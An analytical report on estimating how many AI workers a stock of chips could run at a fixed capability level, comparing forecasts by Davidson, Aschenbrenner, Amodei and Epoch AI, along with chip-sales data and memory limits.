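# How fast the number of AI systems at a given capability level grows, and what that means for control of labour

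## What is counted, and what its growth depends on

The size of an AI workforce is the number of people whose work the available AI chips could do, on tasks that AI models can already perform. Forecasters want this count because it could grow far faster than any human workforce. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, expects jobs to grow in 2026 by 3.1 per cent in low-income countries and by 0.5 per cent in upper-middle-income ones (Lennon, 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*). Raising and educating a new human worker takes most of two decades. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. A trained model is a file, so its owner can copy it onto as many chips as they can get.

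This contrast is the core of an argument for very fast economic growth. Epoch AI argues, roughly, that a shortage of labour holds growth back. Nobody can double the human population in a year, but companies have doubled their stocks of AI chips in about that time. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, the workforce could therefore grow many times faster than it does now, and the economy with it. The argument depends heavily on full substitution, and present models cannot do everything that people do. Still, the number of AI workers matters well before that point, so this report asks how fast it grows and who decides what the workers do.

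### The terms

A *capability level* is a fixed standard of performance, such as a particular score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) or a set of tasks that a model completes reliably. One example is fixing bugs that would take a programmer an hour, with a success rate of nine in ten. Being as good as the best model on sale is not a capability level, because that model keeps changing. The most capable models at a given time are called the *frontier*.

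To *train* a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. *Inference* is running the finished model, for example to summarise a contract or write a program. In an analysis of what it calls the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI, Epoch AI points out that developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips but need only a few dozen to run a copy. A developer can spend heavily on training one model and then run many copies of it, which an employer cannot do with a trained person.

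"Copy" can be ambiguous, because a group of chips that holds one copy of a model usually handles many conversations at the same time. An *instance* here means a model working on one stream of tasks. A model that is answering one customer's emails and checking another customer's accounts counts as two instances, even if the same chips serve both.

Language models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A 750-word letter is therefore about 1,000 tokens. Many recent models also work through problems in reasoning tokens, which the user never sees but which still take computing power to produce. A model with a low price per token can therefore be expensive to use if it needs many tokens to finish the job.

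A *human-equivalent worker* is the amount of AI running time that does, on tasks the AI can do, what one person does in a working day. This is the least precise of the definitions. Epoch AI estimated this amount in two ways. One starts from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The other starts from the software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses to measure what they can do. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a working day. For the same chips, the second method therefore gives a workforce between 3 and 33 times smaller than the first. No single figure is right, because the number of tokens needed to match a day of human work depends on the work. GPT-5 translates text, for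 example, with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

*Compute* is computing power, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The *compute stock* is all the AI chips in use at a given time. To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI converts them into *H100 equivalents*, named after a widely used Nvidia chip, by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI. A chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two. By this measure, the stock had passed 15 million when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The stock and the number of chips added each year can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's stock tripled, while new installations were 2.7 times those of the year before.

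Peak speed is also an imperfect guide to how many instances a chip can run. On long tasks, the usual limit is how fast the chip can fetch data from its memory, so its arithmetic units sit partly idle. In a comparison listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity to run agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that this limit matters.

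*Control of labour* is the power to decide what work a workforce does. This power is never complete when the workers are people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, observes that anyone who runs something that large has to convince the staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Staff who are not convinced can work slowly or leave. If AI instances did the work, whoever directed them might not have to convince anybody.

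### The accounting identity

The size of an AI workforce follows from three quantities:

**AI workforce at level *c* = (compute stock × share used to run level *c*) ÷ (compute per human-equivalent worker at level *c*)**

In a hypothetical country with 1 million H100 equivalents, half of them run models at a given capability level, and each human-equivalent worker at that level uses a tenth of a chip. The country's AI workforce at that level is 500,000 ÷ 0.1, or 5 million.

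This is bookkeeping, and it holds by definition. All the doubt sits in the three inputs, above all in the denominator, which has parts of its own. Compute per worker is the number of tokens in a working day, times the operations per token, divided by the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the model really achieves. Operations per token come to about two for every parameter that the model uses in producing the token. The achieved fraction is low: Epoch AI assumed somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent for inference. That range alone moves the answer by a factor of six. (Chips also run through the night, so a full day of chip time goes up against eight hours of human work.)

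The inverse of the denominator is close to what AI researchers call *software efficiency*, the amount of work at a fixed capability level that one unit of compute yields with the algorithms and models available at the time. Software efficiency doubles when a new model does the same job on the same chips with half the operations.

The formula covers only tasks at level *c* or below, so a workforce of 5 million at a level that includes debugging but not managing a project contains no project managers. It also gives the number of systems that could run, which may be well above the number anyone has a use for. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis in which the chips now being installed could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked in the headline whether there would be work for them.

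### Why growth rates multiply

Because the identity contains only multiplication and division, yearly growth factors multiply. Suppose the compute stock doubles in a year, the share stays the same, and the compute that a worker needs falls to a quarter. The workforce then grows by a factor of 2 × 1 × 4 = 8. At that rate, one million workers become 8 million after one year and 64 million after two. A human workforce that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 70 years to grow eightfold.

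Unlike the other two factors, the share of chips running the model cannot exceed 100 per cent. A company that moves from running a model on 10 per cent of its chips to running it on all of them gets a one-time tenfold increase in workers. That could matter a great deal in a single year, but sustained growth has to come from more chips or less compute per worker.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They put growth in the compute available for inference at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in inference efficiency at about tenfold. Multiplied together, these give an "AI population" that could grow 25-fold a year, compared with the 4 per cent they used for human researchers.

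An error in one factor carries through to the yearly growth rate and compounds over time. If efficiency improved threefold a year instead of tenfold, the yearly growth factor would be 7.5 instead of 25. After three years, the number of AI systems would have grown about 420-fold instead of about 15,600-fold. Either figure far exceeds the growth of any human workforce, but they are too far apart to support a forecast of how many AI workers there will be in a particular year.

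The factors are also not independent. More chips can lower the compute per worker, because a developer can use some of them for better training. Epoch AI derives the combined effect from two assumptions. The first is that, with the model held fixed, doubling inference compute *I* doubles output, because it runs twice as many copies. The second is that a developer can cut training compute *T* by a factor *x* and keep the same performance by using *x*ᵇ times as much inference compute. A developer that cut training compute to a single unit would therefore need *I* × *T*ᵇ of inference compute to keep output the same. With the model fixed at that level, output is proportional to inference compute, so output in general is proportional to *I* × *T*ᵇ. Epoch AI's earlier work puts *b* at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If *b* is exactly 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output, because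 the developer has twice as much inference compute and each copy needs half as much.

The trade works only within a span of a few orders of magnitude, and it has a limit because no model can produce a token with less than about one operation. Within that span, some apparent software progress comes from buying more hardware. So in a forecast that multiplies a hardware trend by a software trend, stopping the first should also slow the second.

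### Three numbers that people confuse

The question "How many AI workers will there be?" can mean at least three things: how many can run on the day a capability level is first reached, how fast that number grows afterwards with the level held fixed, or how many copies of the newest model can run at any given time. In an invented example that shows the difference, the number of chips that run models triples every year. A new, more capable model also comes out each year, and it needs three times as much compute per worker as its predecessor did at launch. Meanwhile, the compute needed per worker at any capability level already reached falls to a quarter of its previous value each year.

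| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running models | 100,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| Workers at level A | 1 million | 12 million | 144 million |
| Workers at level B | none | 1 million | 12 million |
| Workers at level C | none | none | 1 million |

Each figure assumes that all the chips run models at that one level, so the figures in a column are alternatives and cannot be added together. The number of workers at level A grows twelvefold a year. The newest model each year has 1 million workers, because the compute needed per worker grows at the same rate as the supply of chips. The AI workforce can therefore appear to grow explosively or not at all, depending on which level is counted, and much of the disagreement over forecasts of "millions of copies" seems to reflect this difference.

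Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. The same chips could instead run billions of agents on efficient open models, which anyone can download.

The number of AI workers on the first day depends on how the developer reached the capability level. A model can perform better if it reasons at length before it answers, or makes many attempts and keeps the one that passes a check. Epoch AI lists both among the techniques that reduce training compute but increase inference compute. A developer who relies on them reaches a level sooner but needs a lot of compute per worker, so the first workforce is small. Other techniques use more training compute to reduce inference compute. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small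 model needs much less compute to run. If a developer first reaches a level through heavy use of inference compute and then distills the model, the number of workers will start low and rise very steeply.

### More copies, faster copies, better copies

When models become four times as efficient, their owner can run four times as many instances, run them faster, let them think for longer, or switch to a more capable model that uses all the compute saved. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches its figure of 25-fold growth by assuming that the whole gain goes into running more instances. MacAskill and Moorhouse state this assumption and expect it to understate the growth in useful work, because a given number of more capable AIs will often achieve far more than twice as many older ones would. They also note that in practice people tend to use models close to the frontier. The workforce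 at an older, fixed capability level therefore remains mostly hypothetical, because the chips that could run it are being used for better models.

Counting instances leaves out their speed. An instance that works at ten times human pace is one instance but ten human-equivalent workers, so the gap between the two counts widens as models get faster. Even the number of human-equivalent workers doesn't show how long a job will take. Ten instances at human pace and one instance at ten times that pace do the same amount of work in a day if the work divides into separate pieces. If it consists of ten steps that must be done in order, each taking a person a day, the fast instance finishes in a day and the ten slow ones take ten days. Epoch AI acknowledged that its own estimate of digital workers glossed over how fast the systems run.

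Quality is harder still to convert into numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in some fields an exceptional researcher can be hundreds of times more productive than a peer, although human brains and educations differ only modestly. Present models also fail at some tasks however much inference compute they get, so adding instances doesn't help with those tasks. A company with 50 million instances of last year's model may well have a larger workforce for routine work than a rival with 1 million instances of a frontier model, but it has no workforce for tasks that only the frontier model can do.

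## Calculations of how many AI workers could run

The chips that trained a model can also run it. Training takes far more chips than running a single copy, so the first forecasters who counted future AI workers asked how many copies the training chips could run. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

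Suppose that training a model takes 10³⁰ operations (a 1 followed by 30 zeros) and that running one copy at human pace takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same number of operations used in training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year.

### Copies on the training chips

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did the calculation for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He estimated that its training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days. Since 115 days is about 10 million seconds, the chips must have performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

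He then needed the size of the model, which OpenAI had not published. Under a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, a developer gets the most from a training budget by using about 20 tokens of text for every parameter. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters needs 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², operations. Setting this equal to 3 × 10²⁵ gives about 500 billion parameters. Running a model takes two operations per parameter per token, or about 10¹² operations per token for a model of this size, so the training chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson counted every 10 tokens a second as one copy of GPT-4, which gives 300,000 copies. He considered 10 tokens a second a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks.

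For later models, he assumed ten times the parameters and ten times the training data in each generation. Training compute then rises 100-fold, and so does the number of chips if training takes equally long. Each token takes ten times as much compute, because the model is ten times larger. The developer can therefore run ten times as many copies with each generation, which gives 3 million of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

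The parameter count, *N*, cancels out of this calculation. If a developer trains a model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds, the chips perform 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. Generating a token takes 2*N* operations, so the same chips can later generate 3*D*/*T* tokens a second, three times the rate at which they processed the training data. The number of copies therefore depends on the amount of training data, the length of training and how many tokens a second count as one worker. A larger model trained on the same data in the same time needs more chips, but it also needs proportionally more operations per token, so the number of copies stays the same.

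Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Davidson's figure for GPT-4 and far fewer than the 5 trillion he assumed for its successor. A GPT-5 token therefore takes 17 to 100 times less compute than he expected. But GPT-5 also generates many tokens for reasoning, and chips usually run at a lower fraction of their peak speed when they generate text than when they train a model. The first difference raises the number of AI workers that could run and the other two lower it, so the tenfold growth per generation may be roughly right or badly wrong.

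In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, assumed instead that the cost per token of frontier models would stay about the same. One reason was that OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 in 2024 than it had for GPT-3 at release. The other was that better algorithms could offset the cost of running larger models. Suppose *effective* training compute, meaning chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, rises 10,000-fold. Under Chinchilla scaling, the best model size grows with the square root of that compute, so the model becomes 100 times larger. If better algorithms account for a factor of 100 within the 10,000, and they save as much compute in running the model as in training it, the cost per token stays flat. Aschenbrenner granted that savings in training often, but not always, carry over to inference. He equated human thinking with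 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate, and estimated that perhaps 100 million human-equivalents could run, and that they would soon afterwards work at more than ten times human speed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances" of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the number of instances on the chip clusters he expected by about 2027, and the speed on models at the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Multiplying the number of instances by their speed gives the equivalent of at least tens of millions of human workers.

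The three forecasts in the millions are not all independent, because Davidson and Amodei both assume that the chips used for training are reused to run copies. Aschenbrenner instead based his figure on the fleets of inference chips that he expected to exist by then. If the training chips are reused, then the more compute it takes to train the first human-level AI, the more copies its developer can run at once. In a 2023 report on how quickly AI might take off, Davidson considered a case in which training takes 10³⁶ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁶ operations per second. The compute in that scenario would run about 3 trillion AIs on software research alone.

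### The same model, four counts

Suppose that in 2030 a developer spends 100 days training a human-level model, using 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations, about 9,000 times as many as for GPT-4. The training chips would then perform 2.2 × 10²² operations a second. Suppose also that one AI worker generates ten words, or 13.3 tokens, a second. Even with these figures fixed, the number of workers the chips could run depends almost entirely on how much compute each worker is assumed to need.

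| Assumption | Workers in 2030 |
|---|---|
| A token keeps the same ratio to training compute as for GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| The model has 100 times GPT-4's parameters and runs on 102 million H100 equivalents | 20 million |
| A worker needs as much compute as a human brain | 22 million |
| A token costs no more than it did for GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |

The lowest figure is the easiest to dismiss because it assumes that developers never train on more text than OpenAI used for GPT-3, and they already do. It holds fixed GPT-3's ratio of training operations to operations per generated token, which is about 900 billion, or three times the number of training tokens. Using GPT-4's ratio instead gives 52,000 workers, or 520,000 if GPT-4 uses only a tenth of its parameters for any one token, as some outside analysts believe.

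The figure of 20 million AI workers starts from Benjamin Todd's estimate that one H100 running GPT-4 produces about 256 tokens a second, after accounting for the chip's memory limits. A model 100 times larger would produce about 2.6 tokens a second. If later chips reached 50 per cent of their theoretical maximum instead of 15 per cent, the number of workers would rise to 65 million.

The usual source for estimates of the brain's computing power is Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a human brain, given the right software, which could be very hard to write. This method doesn't take the model's size or tokens into account.

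The estimate of 6.1 billion workers starts from ChatGPT usage. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT had 13 million daily users, who each sent 15 queries and received 2,000 tokens per query. With twice as many users, to allow for later growth, OpenAI would have generated 9 million tokens a second, equal to 675,000 workers. If the compute needed per token never changes, 9,000 times the compute means 9,000 times the workers. This extends Aschenbrenner's assumption to 2030 and leaves no compute for making each token more capable.

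All four figures count copies that run around the clock. Converted to human workers with eight-hour days, they would be three times as high. This adjustment is small compared with the difference between the first and last rows, which is a factor of nearly 800,000.

### OpenAI's workforce in 2025

Estimates based on existing chips and customers have a firmer starting point than those based on a training run in 2030. For Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how many tokens OpenAI produced each day and divided that by the number of tokens in a day of human work (*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*).

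They estimated daily token output in two ways. For the first, they used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s and used 44 per cent of it, or some 480,000 H100 equivalents, to run models. At the fraction of peak speed they assumed for inference, these chips perform around 10²⁵ operations a day. A GPT-5 token takes between 100 and 600 billion operations, so the chips can produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

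The second estimate was based on customer usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would handle about 4 billion a day by September, or 16 trillion tokens a day at an assumed 4,000 tokens per message. Denain and his co-authors added a quarter for companies using the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion. As a check, they cited Google's report of 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, though a count of tokens "processed" may include text that the models only read.

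The last input is the number of tokens per worker. Epoch AI used both measures described earlier, the speed of human thought and GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks. The table also shows how many AI workers the same 19 trillion tokens would support at the rates Davidson and Aschenbrenner chose.

| What counts as human work | Tokens in an eight-hour day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 | 396 million |
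| Human thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 79 million |
| Davidson's 10 tokens a second | 288,000 | 66 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, lowest use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, highest use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate, after blending its two measures, was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is so wide that the median is of little use by itself. Denain and colleagues write "tens of millions" in their abstract, which is closer to the estimate based on the speed of thought than to their own median. The two rows in the table based on METR's tasks seem the most useful, because they reflect what a model needed to get work done. The others are based on how fast people think, and nobody has shown that a token of GPT-5's reasoning is equivalent to a token of human thought.

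Seven million digital workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million, and hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the frontier AI companies, but only about a five-hundredth of the world's working population. The usage-based estimate counts tokens that OpenAI was already producing for customers in 2025, so moving these workers to other tasks would have required OpenAI to stop answering ChatGPT users or find more chips.

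Epoch AI compared its token-based estimate of 7 million AI workers with one based on the brain's computation. Chips that perform 10²⁵ operations a day perform a little over 10²⁰ a second, enough for about 100,000 brains at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the ratio is about 70. Even 70 overstates the difference between the methods, because the token count compares a full day of chip time with an eight-hour human working day, while the brain count assumes the brains run all day. With eight-hour days for the brains too, the chips could run about 350,000 of them, 20 times fewer than the token-based estimate.

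Generating GPT-5 tokens at the speed of human thought takes at most 5 × 10¹² operations a second, 200 times less than Carlsmith's figure for a brain. Language models appear to need much less compute than a brain would for the tasks they can do. A brain also does much that GPT-5 cannot, such as guiding a body through a crowded kitchen, so only some of its operations go into office work. Tokens are the better unit for counting workers at a fixed capability level, and the brain figure is at most a fallback for abilities that no AI has yet.

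### The agents that chips through 2027 could run

A year later, Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents could run on the world's chips rather than one company's. The estimate started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this fast memory, which is built into AI chips, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye used those shipments to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could produce, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind the programming tools Claude Code and Codex.

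This is the source of the range of 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents given earlier. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an agent that never stops works the hours of 4.2 full-time employees. The agents would therefore work the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work the hours of 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion agents as the upper bound.

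The OpenAI estimate counts tokens rather than hours. An agent that generates 50 tokens a second would produce 180,000 in an hour, toward the low end of what GPT-5 used on a task that takes a programmer an hour. Counting an agent's hour as a human hour is therefore defensible for some software work. It would overstate the output of an agent that spends much of its hour on false starts, and understate the output of one that can translate a novel in a morning.

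The count also assigns every chip to agents, although developers need many chips for training and experiments. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20 per cent of the compute serves paying customers. Applying the same share to the workforce leaves between 28 and 140 million full-time equivalents for hire. Delays in building data centres could also leave some chips idle for a while.

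Li and Bye say the key uncertainty is whether demand will keep up. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But at current API prices, the fifth of the compute that customers pay for would bring in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion. So either customers buy far more than the revenue trend implies, or prices fall, or many of the agents sit idle. The weakest part of this comparison is that it assumes current prices, since the price of a given capability has been dropping fast. If agents become cheaper, they could all be busy and still earn their owners only $1 trillion.

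### One developer's chips or the world's

Forecasts based on reusing training chips assume that the developer of a new model can run it only on its own hardware. Their estimates of how many AI workers could run seem too low for anything beyond the first few months. A company whose AI could replace skilled remote workers would earn revenue from each chip it rented, so it could outbid almost every other cloud customer and use the income to rent more. If two companies had such a model, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run human-level AI whichever company won. A leaked model would spread faster still, because anyone with suitable chips could run it.

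The AI workforce might not grow quickly. A government or cautious company that built the first such system might refuse to run it on machines it didn't control, and rivals would be unlikely to rent out their large stocks of chips. These are good reasons to expect the system to be contained at first, but they don't permanently limit the number of AI workers.

Counting the world's AI compute instead of one developer's raises the estimate by a factor of about 30. OpenAI's estimated 7 million AI workers ran on 480,000 H100 equivalents. At the same rate, the world's stock of 15 million H100 equivalents would support about 220 million workers, if all of it were used to run models and none to train them. The gap exists because, as Epoch AI points out, most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. Their share may become much larger within a few years, which would bring a count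 based on one developer closer to a count for the world.

Calculations that assume the training chips will be reused to run AI workers can also overstate the workforce. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* disputes the common picture in which a company trains a digital AI researcher on a large cluster and then runs millions of instances on the same machines. These digital researchers would need some of the chips for experiments, leaving fewer to run instances. The article adds that most of the compute cloud companies are building will serve customers and is unlikely to go to research.

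### Memory

Davidson's method and the brain-based method both divide one number of operations by another, so they leave out memory, which also limits how many agents chips can run. Chips need to hold only one set of a model's parameters for all the agents they serve, but each agent has its own *cache*, a store of intermediate results for the text it has read and written so far. The cache grows with the length of that text. If a group of chips has 1,000 gigabytes free after loading the model and each agent's cache takes 20 gigabytes, the group can hold 50 agents, even if its arithmetic units could serve 500. Reading the caches for every new token also takes time.

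Epoch AI acknowledged in its OpenAI estimate that a more careful calculation would model the developers' total memory bandwidth directly.

The number of agents per chip therefore depends heavily on how much text each agent keeps in memory. A test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, as NVIDIA describes it, replays recorded programming sessions, averaging about 27,000 tokens of text per request, and counts how many agents a system can serve without falling below set speeds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* repeats NVIDIA's results of 57.5 agents on each GB300 and 1.4 on each H200, an older chip, so the GB300 serves about 41 times as many.

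Epoch AI's own index of inference capacity assumes agents with a much longer text in memory, 262,000 tokens. On this index, the GB300 is only 8 times better than the H200, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In a test with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted, according to the same report.

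This is a reason to be wary of the estimate of 1.9 billion agents. At 57.5 agents per chip, it would require about 33 million GB300s. Spread over the same number of chips, the range for frontier models is one to five agents per chip. Most of the gap between "hundreds of millions" and "billions" therefore comes from the choice of model and the length of its sessions, and very little from uncertainty about the future number of chips.

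### Reasoning makes the first workers scarce

When Davidson made his estimate for GPT-4, chatbots typically answered straight away. Since OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, developers have increasingly let models reason at length before answering. Aschenbrenner predicted this but greatly underestimated how many tokens it would take. His table of what longer reasoning might achieve equates hundreds of thousands of tokens with a week of human work, but GPT-5 used that many on tasks that take a person an hour.

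The first workforce at a new capability level can be far smaller if each AI worker needs a lot of compute. Davidson noted in his 2023 report that AI will be able to do every task with a huge amount of compute per worker before it can do every task cheaply. The AI workforce would at first be smaller than the human one. In the 2030 example, a model that needed 10,000 times as many tokens as a person would cut the chip-based count from 20 million workers to 2,000.

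The more tokens each AI worker uses, the more it costs and the fewer OpenAI could run on its output of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI priced GPT-5 at $10 per million tokens, so a task that takes a programmer an hour cost between $1 and $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the programmer. Suppose that a harder kind of work required much longer reasoning, at the same price per token. An AI that cost as much as the programmer, $400 to $800 for an eight-hour day, could use 40 to 80 million tokens a day. OpenAI could then have run between about 240,000 and 475,000 of them if it had served nobody else. If the work took a billion tokens a day, each worker would cost $10,000 a day and OpenAI could have run only 19,000.

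When a developer first announces that an AI can do some new kind of work, the number of tokens used in the demonstration matters as much as the result. A single success after a billion tokens shows that the capability exists, but the developer may not have millions of AI workers that can do the same thing.

### Workers without whole jobs

All these calculations assume an AI that can do the work, and estimate how many such AI workers could run. Epoch AI said explicitly that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million people in 2025, because GPT-5 couldn't do all the tasks that people do.

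A job also involves deciding what to do next. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) distinguishes a digital employee from an AI assistant, which spends most of its time waiting for a person's next command. A digital employee would take a rough request, such as a report on the company's competitors, break it into steps and work until the report was finished. A chip that can run 50 assistants may not be able to run even one digital employee if the model loses track of the project after a few hours.

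AI systems have done much worse in tests on complete pieces of work than the head counts suggest. In the month that Epoch AI published its figure of 7 million, Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tested several AI agents on real freelance projects, including game development, product design and data analysis. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that the best agent, Manus, produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.8 per cent.

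Newer models are far more capable than those. But in November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. If that standard is the capability level, there were no AI workers at the time, and adding chips would not have created any.

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel mostly makes work faster, while the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. He concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like.

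Poor work also takes up its recipients' time. In a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, which Jones also cites, 40 per cent said they had been sent low-quality AI-generated work in the past month. They or their colleagues then had to redo it. A head count that credits an agent with eight hours of work does not subtract the time spent redoing it.

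## Measured growth in computing power and in the use of AI

Outsiders can measure the stock of computing power better than any other input to an AI workforce. AI chips are physical goods, and most of the companies that sell them publish accounts. But few of those companies say how many chips they sell, so researchers must estimate the number from revenue and prices.

### Counting chips from company accounts

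Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates the number of these chips from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing products. It splits this revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For example, if a model brought in $30 billion at $30,000 a chip, Nvidia would have sold about a million of them.

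The main weakness of these chip estimates is that they depend on uncertain prices. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which consists mainly of the H100 and H200. That makes 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips, 8 per cent above Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, 15 per cent below it. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI raised some of its Hopper price estimates partly in response to Huang's figures.

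The estimates for other companies rest on less evidence. Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue and divides it by a chip price calculated from component costs and profit margins. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then announced that it had 1.4 million. Since a Trainium2 is worth about two-thirds of an H100, the error was about 740,000 H100 equivalents, or less than 5 per cent of the world's stock. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

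Most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The estimate of the world total is probably more accurate, because Nvidia's chips make up most of that total and Huang's figures came close to the model's.

Epoch AI counts chips that sellers have delivered, whether or not anyone has switched them on. If every chip waited six months for installation and the stock doubled every nine months, more than a third of the delivered chips would be idle, but the number in use would still grow at the same rate. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips. This matters little for now, since chips sold in 2022 make up under 2 per cent of the computing power sold from 2022 to 2025.

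### The stock and the additions to it

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted this trend to the computing power sold each quarter rather than to the total stock. By November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put the growth of quarterly sales at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Both estimates describe quarterly sales, but the higher one starts earlier and includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT's release.

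The slowdown is visible in the sales behind the January estimate. These are the third-quarter totals, in H100 equivalents:

| Third quarter | Nvidia | Nvidia and Google | All makers tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | no data | no data |
| 2023 | 343,000 | 394,000 | no data |
| 2024 | 832,000 | 1,015,000 | 1,361,000 |
| 2025 | 2,373,000 | 3,169,000 | 3,892,000 |

Nvidia's sales grew 4.6-fold in the first year, 2.4-fold in the second and 2.9-fold in the third. Gaps in the table also inflate the 3.3-fold figure a little. Epoch AI has no data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei before 2024, so adding them all at once looks like growth. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal because the three companies made less than 10 per cent of the chips in early 2024, but its own data for the same period give them about 25 per cent of the computing power.

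Sales growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI says the evidence for this isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the computing power of Nvidia's chips alone had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Growth of 2.5-fold is close to that trend, so 2023 looks like an exception.

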